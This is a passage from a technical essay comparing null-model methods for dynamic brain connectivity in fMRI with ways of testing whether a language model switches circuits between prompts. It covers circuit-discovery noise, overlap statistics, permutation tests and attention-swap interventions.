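Each product is one moment's contribution. In some moments, called events, the products are large across much of the brain. The small share of time points with the strongest events accounts for much of the connectivity pattern, which suggested that brief, separate episodes of communication might produce functional connectivity.

Some concentration of this kind is unavoidable, because in any steady Gaussian signal the 5% of values furthest from the mean supply about 28% of the variance. In *BOLD cofluctuation 'events' are predicted from static functional connectivity*, Ladwig, Seitzman and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for events in both real scans and a stationary null model, and concluded that static connectivity predicts the events. In the real scans, more than half of the time points resembled the average connectivity and had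 a clear division into networks. So the information about networks is spread over much of the scan, and the events may be the moments when a steady but noisy signal happens to be strongest.

Events also seem to have less practical value than the whole scan. In *Variation in high-amplitude events across the human lifespan*, connectivity during events predicted scores on achievement and intelligence tests better than connectivity at other moments, but static connectivity predicted them best. Static connectivity had an advantage, however, because it used 100 to 1,000 times as many time points.

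Energy landscape analysis, which comes from statistical physics, avoids windows altogether. It reduces each region's activity at each moment to +1 or −1, so seven regions have $2^7 = 128$ possible patterns. It then gives each pattern $\sigma$ an energy,

$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_i h_i\,\sigma_i - \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j ,$$

with the $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$ chosen so that patterns with low energy are the common ones. A pattern with lower energy than all its neighbours counts as a brain state, and the patterns that lead down to it form its basin.

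*Surrogate data analyses of the energy landscape analysis of resting-state brain activity* (Hosaka, Hieda and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with the three standard recipes. It used scans of 1,002 people, combined in pairs because the method needs a lot of data. In a network of seven regions, the real landscapes had average correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with those of their own surrogates, but only 0.48 with real landscapes from other pairs of people. The surrogates therefore reproduced much of what distinguishes one pair from another.

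This isn't surprising, because the fitted energies depend only on how often regions are active and how often their activity matches. Shuffling the time points would leave the landscape unchanged, so the landscape can't show that the brain moves between states.

The order of time points does matter for the transitions between states. In the example that Hosaka and colleagues describe in detail, they compared the transition probabilities in the real data with those in each surrogate:

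| Surrogate | Correlation, all transitions | Correlation, changes of state only |
|---|---|---|
| Static Gaussian | 0.138 | 0.773 |
| Autoregressive, order 1 | 0.992 | 0.697 |
| Shared random phases | 0.999 | 0.953 |

The figures in the first column are near-perfect mostly because they include staying in the same state, which is common when images are only 0.72 seconds apart. For changes of state, the autoregressive surrogate did slightly worse than the static one on this measure, although its probabilities were much closer in size to the real ones. Phase randomisation did well on both measures.

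The surrogates did not reproduce some details, such as the height of the energy barriers between states. Hosaka and colleagues traced this to the step that reduces activity to +1 or −1, which changes the correlations in real and surrogate data differently. When they generated surrogates directly from the reduced data, the landscapes matched almost perfectly.

### Two methods that do find a difference

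*Precision dynamical mapping using topological data analysis reveals a hub-like transition state* (Saggar, Shine and colleagues, 2022) was more successful at telling real scans from surrogates. It used about five hours of resting scans from each of ten people. Its method, Mapper, groups similar brain images into nodes and links two nodes if they share an image. The real data produced more nodes with over 20 links than the phase-randomised or autoregressive surrogates did. The difference appeared in both halves of the data and in 100 other people. Saggar and colleagues interpret the best-connected nodes as a transition state that the brain passes through between other configurations.

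Innovation-driven co-activation pattern analysis (iCAP), which estimates the brief events behind the slow blood signal, also distinguishes real scans from phase-randomised ones. Neither result shows which property differs between the real and phase-randomised scans.

In *System identification and surrogate data analyses imply approximate Gaussianity and non-stationarity*, Matsui, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed four scans from each of 103 people in the Human Connectome Project. They first joined each person's scans together, as researchers often do. They then fitted autoregressive models and examined the residuals, the part of each image that a model does not predict from earlier images. Models of order 1 left clear structure over time in the residuals, but models of order 10, which use the previous 7.2 seconds, removed nearly all of it.

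The residuals had a kurtosis of about 3.4, slightly above the Gaussian value of 3, and differed significantly from a Gaussian in all 103 people. To test whether this explained why the surrogates had failed, Matsui and colleagues shuffled the real residuals in time and fed them back through the autoregressive model. The new surrogates were linear and stationary but had the right non-Gaussian distribution. They came closer to the real data on both Mapper and iCAP, but did not match it.

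Part of the explanation was that the strength of the residuals changed in blocks that lined up with the four scans, even after processing meant to make the scans comparable. Anyone who joins scans to get more data may therefore mistake the boundary between two recordings for a change in brain state.

They then repeated the analysis on single scans. An order-10 model of 100 regions has 100,000 coefficients, too many for one scan, so they used 34 larger regions, which need 11,560. Kurtosis fell to 3.1, and in 382 of the 412 scans the residuals did not differ significantly from a Gaussian. About four scans would fail by chance at the threshold they used, so some of the other 30 probably do depart from a Gaussian. Mapper and iCAP still separated the real scans from their surrogates.

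The remaining explanations were non-stationarity and non-linearity. To test for non-stationarity, Matsui and colleagues cut the residuals into blocks, shuffled the blocks without changing the order within each one, and ran the result through the same autoregressive model to generate artificial data. Episodes shorter than a block mostly survive this shuffling. When the blocks were longer than 100 images, or 72 seconds, neither method found a significant difference between real and artificial data. They conclude that single scans are approximately Gaussian but non-stationary, with changes that last about 70 seconds.

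Longer blocks are bound to match the scan better, because a block as long as the scan would reproduce it exactly. A scan contains only about a dozen blocks of 72 seconds, so the length at which the difference disappears is more informative than the fact that it disappears. That length is a rough estimate, because a real difference can be non-significant.

"Non-stationary" may also be too strong a word. The block test shows that some property of the residuals persists for about a minute. A process that drifts between strong and weak residuals under a fixed rule would give the same result, and it would be stationary by the formal definition.

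Matsui and colleagues also checked whether these changes were biological. They found that the overall strength of the residuals was related to heart rate, breathing and head motion. The link was closest with head motion, even though they had already removed the images with the most movement. The links with heart rate and breathing remained when they controlled for motion statistically and when they used only images with little movement. They interpret the changes as shifts in arousal, which is plausible because people may move more when their arousal changes. But some of the effect could still be an artefact, given the strong link with motion.

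These results are much better evidence of changing activity than of changing connections. In the surrogates that matched the real scans, the matrices $A_l$ stayed fixed and only the residuals varied. If the residuals of all regions grow stronger by the same factor, the correlations between regions don't change once activity has settled at its new level. The study is therefore evidence that activity really fluctuates over about a minute, and that a fixed set of linear interactions can reproduce these fluctuations.

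### A ladder of null models

Kundert-Obando, Pourmotabbed and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal state alters brain network switching and moderates cognitive task performance*, used null models to find out which property of the signal produces an effect. They measured switching rate, which is how often a brain region moves from one group of strongly connected regions to another. They compared alert and drowsy people, using eye tracking in Human Connectome Project data and electrical brain recordings in a smaller Vanderbilt University dataset.

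In the larger dataset, part of the salience network, which responds to important stimuli, switched more in alert people. The default mode network, which is active during mind wandering, switched more in drowsy people. Both effects were small (0.13 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither was significant in the Vanderbilt data after correction for multiple tests.

The researchers then built four null models, each preserving everything in the previous one plus one more property:

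| Null model | Property added | Do the network effects exceed it in the larger dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average activity | Yes |
| 2 | Variation across time and regions | Yes |
| 3 | Correlation with the brain's average signal | Yes |
| 4 | Static correlations between regions | No |

A single null model can show only whether an effect disappears, but with several, the point at which it disappears suggests the cause. Here, differences in static correlation between alert and drowsy people are enough to produce the differences in switching. Sampling error may explain this. Weaker correlations are noisier in short windows, so an algorithm would reassign regions more often even if their true grouping stayed the same.

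Static correlations differed between alert and drowsy people in the larger dataset, so arousal is still relevant to connectivity. But the result suggests that, for these networks, the switching rate adds little information beyond an ordinary correlation over the whole scan.

The one exception was a region covering parts of the thalamus and caudate, deep structures that pass signals to and from the cortex. It switched more in alert people in both datasets, and the effect was larger than under any of the four null models. The brainstem's main route for regulating arousal passes through the thalamus, so an effect there is plausible, and the replication makes it unlikely to be due to chance.

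Switching may also carry information about behaviour that static correlation lacks. People with more switching across the whole brain did better on a test of reasoning about relations between objects if they were alert during the resting scan, but worse if they were drowsy. Static correlation showed no significant interaction with alertness, but neither did switching on the other task, which tested working memory. The researchers call the finding preliminary.

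## What would show that a language model has switched circuits?

The most convincing evidence would come from an intervention. If a model treats two prompts differently because its gates have different values, running one prompt with the other's gate values should change the output in a predictable way. A difference between two measured circuits is much weaker evidence, because measured circuits can differ even when the model's connections, gates and procedure are the same. Null models can help interpret such differences, as they do in brain imaging, but language models need different null models from those used there.

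### When only the activity changes

In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge's contribution is the activity of the source feature times the connection weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5 on two prompts, and the source's activity is 2 on the first and 6 on the second, so the contributions are 1 and 3. If a researcher prunes every edge below 1.5, this edge appears only in the second graph, although the connection is the same in both.

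Pruning by share has a similar effect. An edge that contributes 3 on both prompts supplies half of the target's input if the total is 6, but only a tenth if other sources raise the total to 30. Pruning could keep the edge in one graph and remove it from the other, even though its own activity and weight are the same in both.

The remedy is to compare the numbers before pruning. If $E = a\,w$ is the contribution, bars are averages over the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the difference between them, then

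$$\Delta E = \bar w\,\Delta a + \bar a\,\Delta w .$$

In the first example, $\Delta a$ is 4 and $\bar w$ is 0.5, so the change in activity accounts for the whole difference of 2. In the earlier example of a head that attended less to the source on one prompt, the activity stayed at 4 and the weight fell from 0.45 to 0.05, so the change in weight accounts for the whole difference of 1.6. (Pagan and colleagues split the effect of context in their rats in the same way.)

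Even if only the activity changed at this edge, a gate earlier in the model may have caused the change. To check whether any weight changed further back, one would have to repeat the calculation for the edges into the source feature, then for the edges into the features that feed it.

### How much do two traces of one circuit overlap?

Researchers often compare the overlap between two circuits with the overlap between two random sets. Circuits exceed this baseline very easily. Kervadec and colleagues found an overlap about 20 standard deviations above it even for passages with no task in common. Such a result shows that the circuits have something in common, which few people doubt. To detect a switch, we need to know how much two traces differ when the mechanism is the same.

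Take an invented model with 100 parts and a fixed circuit of ten. A tracing method finds each of the ten with a probability of 80% and fills the gaps with random parts from the other 90, so every trace has ten parts. Each true part appears in both of two traces with a probability of $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the traces share about 6.4 parts. (Matching random parts add only about 0.04.) This gives

$$J \approx \frac{6.4}{20 - 6.4} \approx 0.47 .$$

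Two random sets of ten would have an index of about 0.05. The traces overlap about nine times as much as chance predicts, yet about half or more of their combined parts appear in only one trace, even though the mechanism is the same. The index also varies a lot between pairs. If the method finds each part independently, about four-fifths of pairs have an index between 0.33 and 0.67.

Now suppose that two of the ten parts do change between two kinds of prompt. Traces from different kinds share about 5.1 parts, and the index falls to about 0.34. Nobody could detect that drop from one pair of traces, but it would show up in an average over many pairs. Dividing the shared parts between kinds by the shared parts within a kind gives $5.12/6.4 = 0.8$, which is the true share of common parts. This correction assumes that the method's errors on different prompts are independent, so it would fail if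 the method made the same mistake every time.

### How noisy are real measurements?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this kind of noise in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model completes a range of years with a later year.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured each edge's effect exactly by ablating it on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they used edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So some of the variation comes from the estimate, but a good deal remains when the effects are measured exactly.

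They then drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and found a circuit from each. The circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. By the arithmetic above, we would get roughly that value if the method recovered each edge 85% of the time. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would require a recovery rate of about 94%.

Circuits from paraphrased prompts were more alike, with an average index of 0.799. Rephrasing prompts shouldn't make an estimate less noisy, so the two figures probably aren't comparable. For one thing, the study did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

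Many of these circuits also matched the full model poorly. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little from their instability about circuits that work. The greater-than results are more worrying. Two settings of the same method gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges, each of which disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, but the circuits shared only three edges (an index of 0.086).

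Better scoring removes some of the noise. Where EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activity by an average slope, the CEAP method from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* multiplies the change at each step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one by the slope at that step:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big),$$

where $M$ is the output measure, $x^k$ is the input at step $k$ and $a^k$ is the edge's activity there. Suppose the activity rises by 4 in the first half of the path and then stays constant, and the output rises by the same amount before levelling off. The edge's true effect is 4. CEAP gives $1 \times 4 + 0 \times 0 = 4$, but EAP-IG gives $4 \times \tfrac12 = 2$. In the experiments, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

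The same researchers used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise probably doesn't explain this gap, because it would also have reduced the overlap within groups. But a template also fixes some of the words, and different words could change the activity of many features without changing any connections.

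In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. Circuits for different tasks also came to overlap more, to a comparable extent, so the greater overlap between templates does not show that sparse training merged their circuits.

### Can one computation have many circuits?

Better measurement would not remove all the disagreement, because a network can contain several correct circuits for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, each of the 85 could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in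 about 536 different ways.

Some of the 85 perfect circuits are presumably near-duplicates, since adding an idle unit to one gives another. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but argue that someone needs to show why it would disappear.

Different edges are evidence of a switch only if each circuit also fails on the prompts used to find the other. This test can mislead on single prompts, because faithfulness divides the circuit's change in output by the full model's, which can be close to zero. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two outputs differ by only 0.2. In one case from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a circuit of 31 edges missed the ideal score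 of 1 by 0.27, and a larger circuit for the same prompt missed it by about 80. Also reporting the difference between the circuit's output and the model's would help readers avoid mistaking such a score for a change of mechanism.

### What random circuits and random graphs can test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to bring formal statistics to circuits. They applied three strict tests:

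- In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts.
- In the independence test, ablating the circuit should leave a model whose performance is unrelated to the full model's.
- In the minimality test, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing most edges from random paths added to it.

Two circuits that a compiler had written into small models passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. The tests are very strict, though, and those two circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges.

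None of the three tests can detect a switch. A circuit that does much better than the model on half the prompts and much worse on the other half would pass the equivalence test, even if the model used different mechanisms for the two halves. Comparing a circuit with random ones shows only that it stands out from them. One could adapt this approach by comparing the circuit with circuits found on new samples of the same kind of prompt instead.

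Another option is to compare whole graphs by counting motifs, which are small patterns of connections. In a feedforward loop, for example, A affects C both directly and through B. If a graph contains $N$ such loops, and random graphs contain $\mu$ on average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the motif's score is

$$z = \frac{N - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), which proposes bringing such methods from neuroscience into interpretability but reports no experiments, recommends random graphs that preserve the order of the layers, the density of edges and the number of edges at each node. The advice makes sense because signals in a single pass through a transformer only travel forwards, so an attribution graph never contains a cycle. Every attribution graph would therefore appear to avoid cycles when compared with random graphs whose edges can point either way. Feedforward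 loops also arise easily in a model where every component can send its output to all later ones.

Even with suitable random graphs, motif counts are a poor test for switching because they don't depend on what the nodes represent. The graphs for "Mary and John" and for 36+59 could have identical counts but share no features. Two graphs for the same prompt could also have different counts if a researcher pruned one more heavily.

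### Ruling out the duller explanations first

A sensible procedure would test the least interesting explanations first and stop when one accounts for the difference. The order below is a proposal based on the results so far, not an established protocol.

| What might differ | How to check | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the measurement | Find circuits from several samples of the same kind of prompt | No evidence of a switch if these differ as much as circuits for different kinds |
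| Activity | Compare connection weights as well as edge contributions | The same connections carry stronger or weaker signals |
| Gates | Compare attention patterns, active units and selected experts, then swap them | The same components exchange information along different paths |
| Signals | Compare the directions of the signals between components, then swap them | The same path carries different information |
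| Components | Ablate each circuit's distinctive parts on both kinds of prompt, with capacity-matched controls | The model depends on different parts |

The first check must use the same discovery method throughout, because Li and Subramani found that circuits from two methods on the same task overlapped less than circuits from one method on two different tasks. The check must also repeat the discovery step, which Rai and colleagues did not do when they used a bootstrap to estimate their noise floor.

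A permutation test could then compare the two kinds of prompt. Suppose a researcher has circuits for 20 prompts that begin "Mary and John" and 20 that begin "John and Mary". The test statistic is the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits with the same name order, minus the average for pairs with different orders. The researcher shuffles the name-order labels 999 times and recomputes the statistic each time. If no shuffle gives a value as large as the original, $p = 1/1000$. The test assumes only that the labels would be interchangeable if name order made no difference.

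With enough prompts, however, almost any change of wording would produce a statistically significant difference. A useful control is a change that should not alter the model's procedure, such as replacing "store" with "park". If that produces an equally large gap, the effect of name order does not show that the model has switched circuits.

Researchers would also need to decide on the details of the test in advance. *A Path Already Walked* recommends that they state what the nodes and edges are, which prompts define the graph, what the null model is, and which behaviour the graph should predict. It warns that the cut-off for edges, the prompts and the null model can each change the answer.

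### Imposing one prompt's gates on another

A different gate value does not by itself show that a model has switched circuits, because the gate may not affect the model's behaviour. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated attention heads whose patterns fitted a task, using matched random heads as a control, across four tasks and three models. The procedure could be applied to every model, but it did not identify a consistent circuit across them. Xu concludes that a fitting attention pattern does not establish that a head causes the behaviour.

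Swapping the pattern is a direct test. The experimenter records a head's attention pattern $A^{(1)}$ on one prompt and imposes it on another, so that the head adds

$$\sum_j A^{(1)}_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x^{(2)}_j$$

to position $i$. The head now attends where it did on the first prompt, but copies the information it finds there on the second. If the answer changes accordingly, the difference in routing was responsible. The opposite swap, which keeps the pattern and replaces the vectors $x_j$, tests for a difference in content. Both swaps need prompts whose positions correspond.

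Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, used this kind of intervention to study why models abandon correct answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a passage that argued for a wrong option, and compared each with a version that replaced the passage with a neutral sentence. When the persuasion worked, they restored one component at a time to its value from the neutral version. Restoring most components made almost no difference, but restoring any of a few heads in the middle layers brought back much of the correct answer's probability. In Llama 3, head 24 of layer 17 had the largest effect. The researchers found similar heads in Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

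These heads copy whichever option they attend to. When the team applied the fixed matrices $W_O W_V$ of the Llama head to the average vector for each option, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's usual output for that option. They then patched only the attention pattern, and conclude that persuasion works mainly by redirecting attention. They traced the redirection to earlier heads, which read keywords in the passage and change one direction in the vectors for the options. Altering that direction by hand steered the model's choice.

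This is good evidence that the routing changes, and the study also describes the change with one gated circuit. The heads that read the keywords, the direction they write to and the heads that copy an option are the same whether or not the passage persuades the model. However, the patching experiments used only prompts on which persuasion had succeeded. The answers were also always single letters, so the circuit may not cover persuasion in free text.

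Researchers can also change attention by degrees. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies cues that push a model towards a particular lettered answer. It adds $\log\lambda$ to the scores of the cue's tokens before softmax, which multiplies their weights by $\lambda$ before all the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If a cue has an attention weight of 0.2, then $\lambda = 4$ raises it to $0.8/(0.8+0.8) = 0.5$, and $\lambda = 1/4$ lowers it to about 0.06. An answer that shifts steadily with $\lambda$ would be better evidence than a single swap. The paper also freezes some heads while changing others, and uses random sets of heads of the same size as controls.

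Replacing the outputs of chosen heads with outputs from a donor prompt can transfer content as well as procedure. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) controls for this by repeating the test with a donor that follows the same rule but uses different random tokens. Any effect that remains must come from something other than the particular tokens. For IOI, one could use a donor with the same sentence structure and new names. If it changed the answer's position as reliably as a donor with the original names, the heads would probably be carrying information about structure.

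Swaps are harder to interpret for ReLU units than for attention. In the two-path network with $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 2$, keeping $c = 0$ but forcing the gates to their values for $c = 1$ gives an output of $8 - 10 = -2$, which is wrong for either context. The first path is open but lacks the 10 that $c = 1$ normally adds. An attention pattern is separate from the vectors it multiplies, so swapping it avoids this problem, but the swap can still give later layers a combination of signals that no real prompt produces.

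A swap that has no effect is also ambiguous, because other heads may compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Running the swap twice, once with the other attention patterns free to change and once with them frozen, would help measure the compensation.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

Interpretability researchers can read every weight and gate in a language model, and running a prompt again gives the same activity apart from rounding errors. Nothing in a model is equivalent to a participant moving their head or falling asleep during a brain scan. If two circuits for the same prompt differ, the cause is a choice the researchers made, such as which corrupted prompt or cut-off to use.

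Interpretability researchers can measure a model's attention patterns exactly, and almost any two prompts produce slightly different ones. So although a neuroscientist may struggle to show that a connection changed at all, an interpretability researcher has to show that the change matters.

The standard methods for generating surrogate scans mostly don't transfer to language models. Phase randomisation and autoregressive models both depend on the order of the time points, and a collection of prompts has no natural order. Shuffling the prompt labels serves the purpose of surrogate data better than copying these methods would.

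The tokens within a text have an order. *A Path Already Walked* suggests looking for patterns of connectivity that recur across a text, and says the idea fails if these patterns don't predict behaviour on new data. But shuffling the tokens would change the text and its meaning, and randomising the phases of the model's activity would produce vectors that probably no text could produce.

Interpretability researchers can build models in which they know whether the circuit switches. The compiled models that Shi and colleagues used each have a known circuit, so differences between repeated traces of it would be errors. Bayat Makou's models, which follow one of two rules depending on a cue, do switch circuits. Testing a discovery method on both kinds would show how often it reports a false switch and how often it misses a real one. These models are tiny, so the error rates might differ in a large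 model.

Vidaurre warns that a positive test holds only relative to the model the test is based on. This warning still applies to attribution graphs, because another transcoder might divide the same computation into different features and connections. Attention patterns do not have this problem, because they are part of the language model itself.
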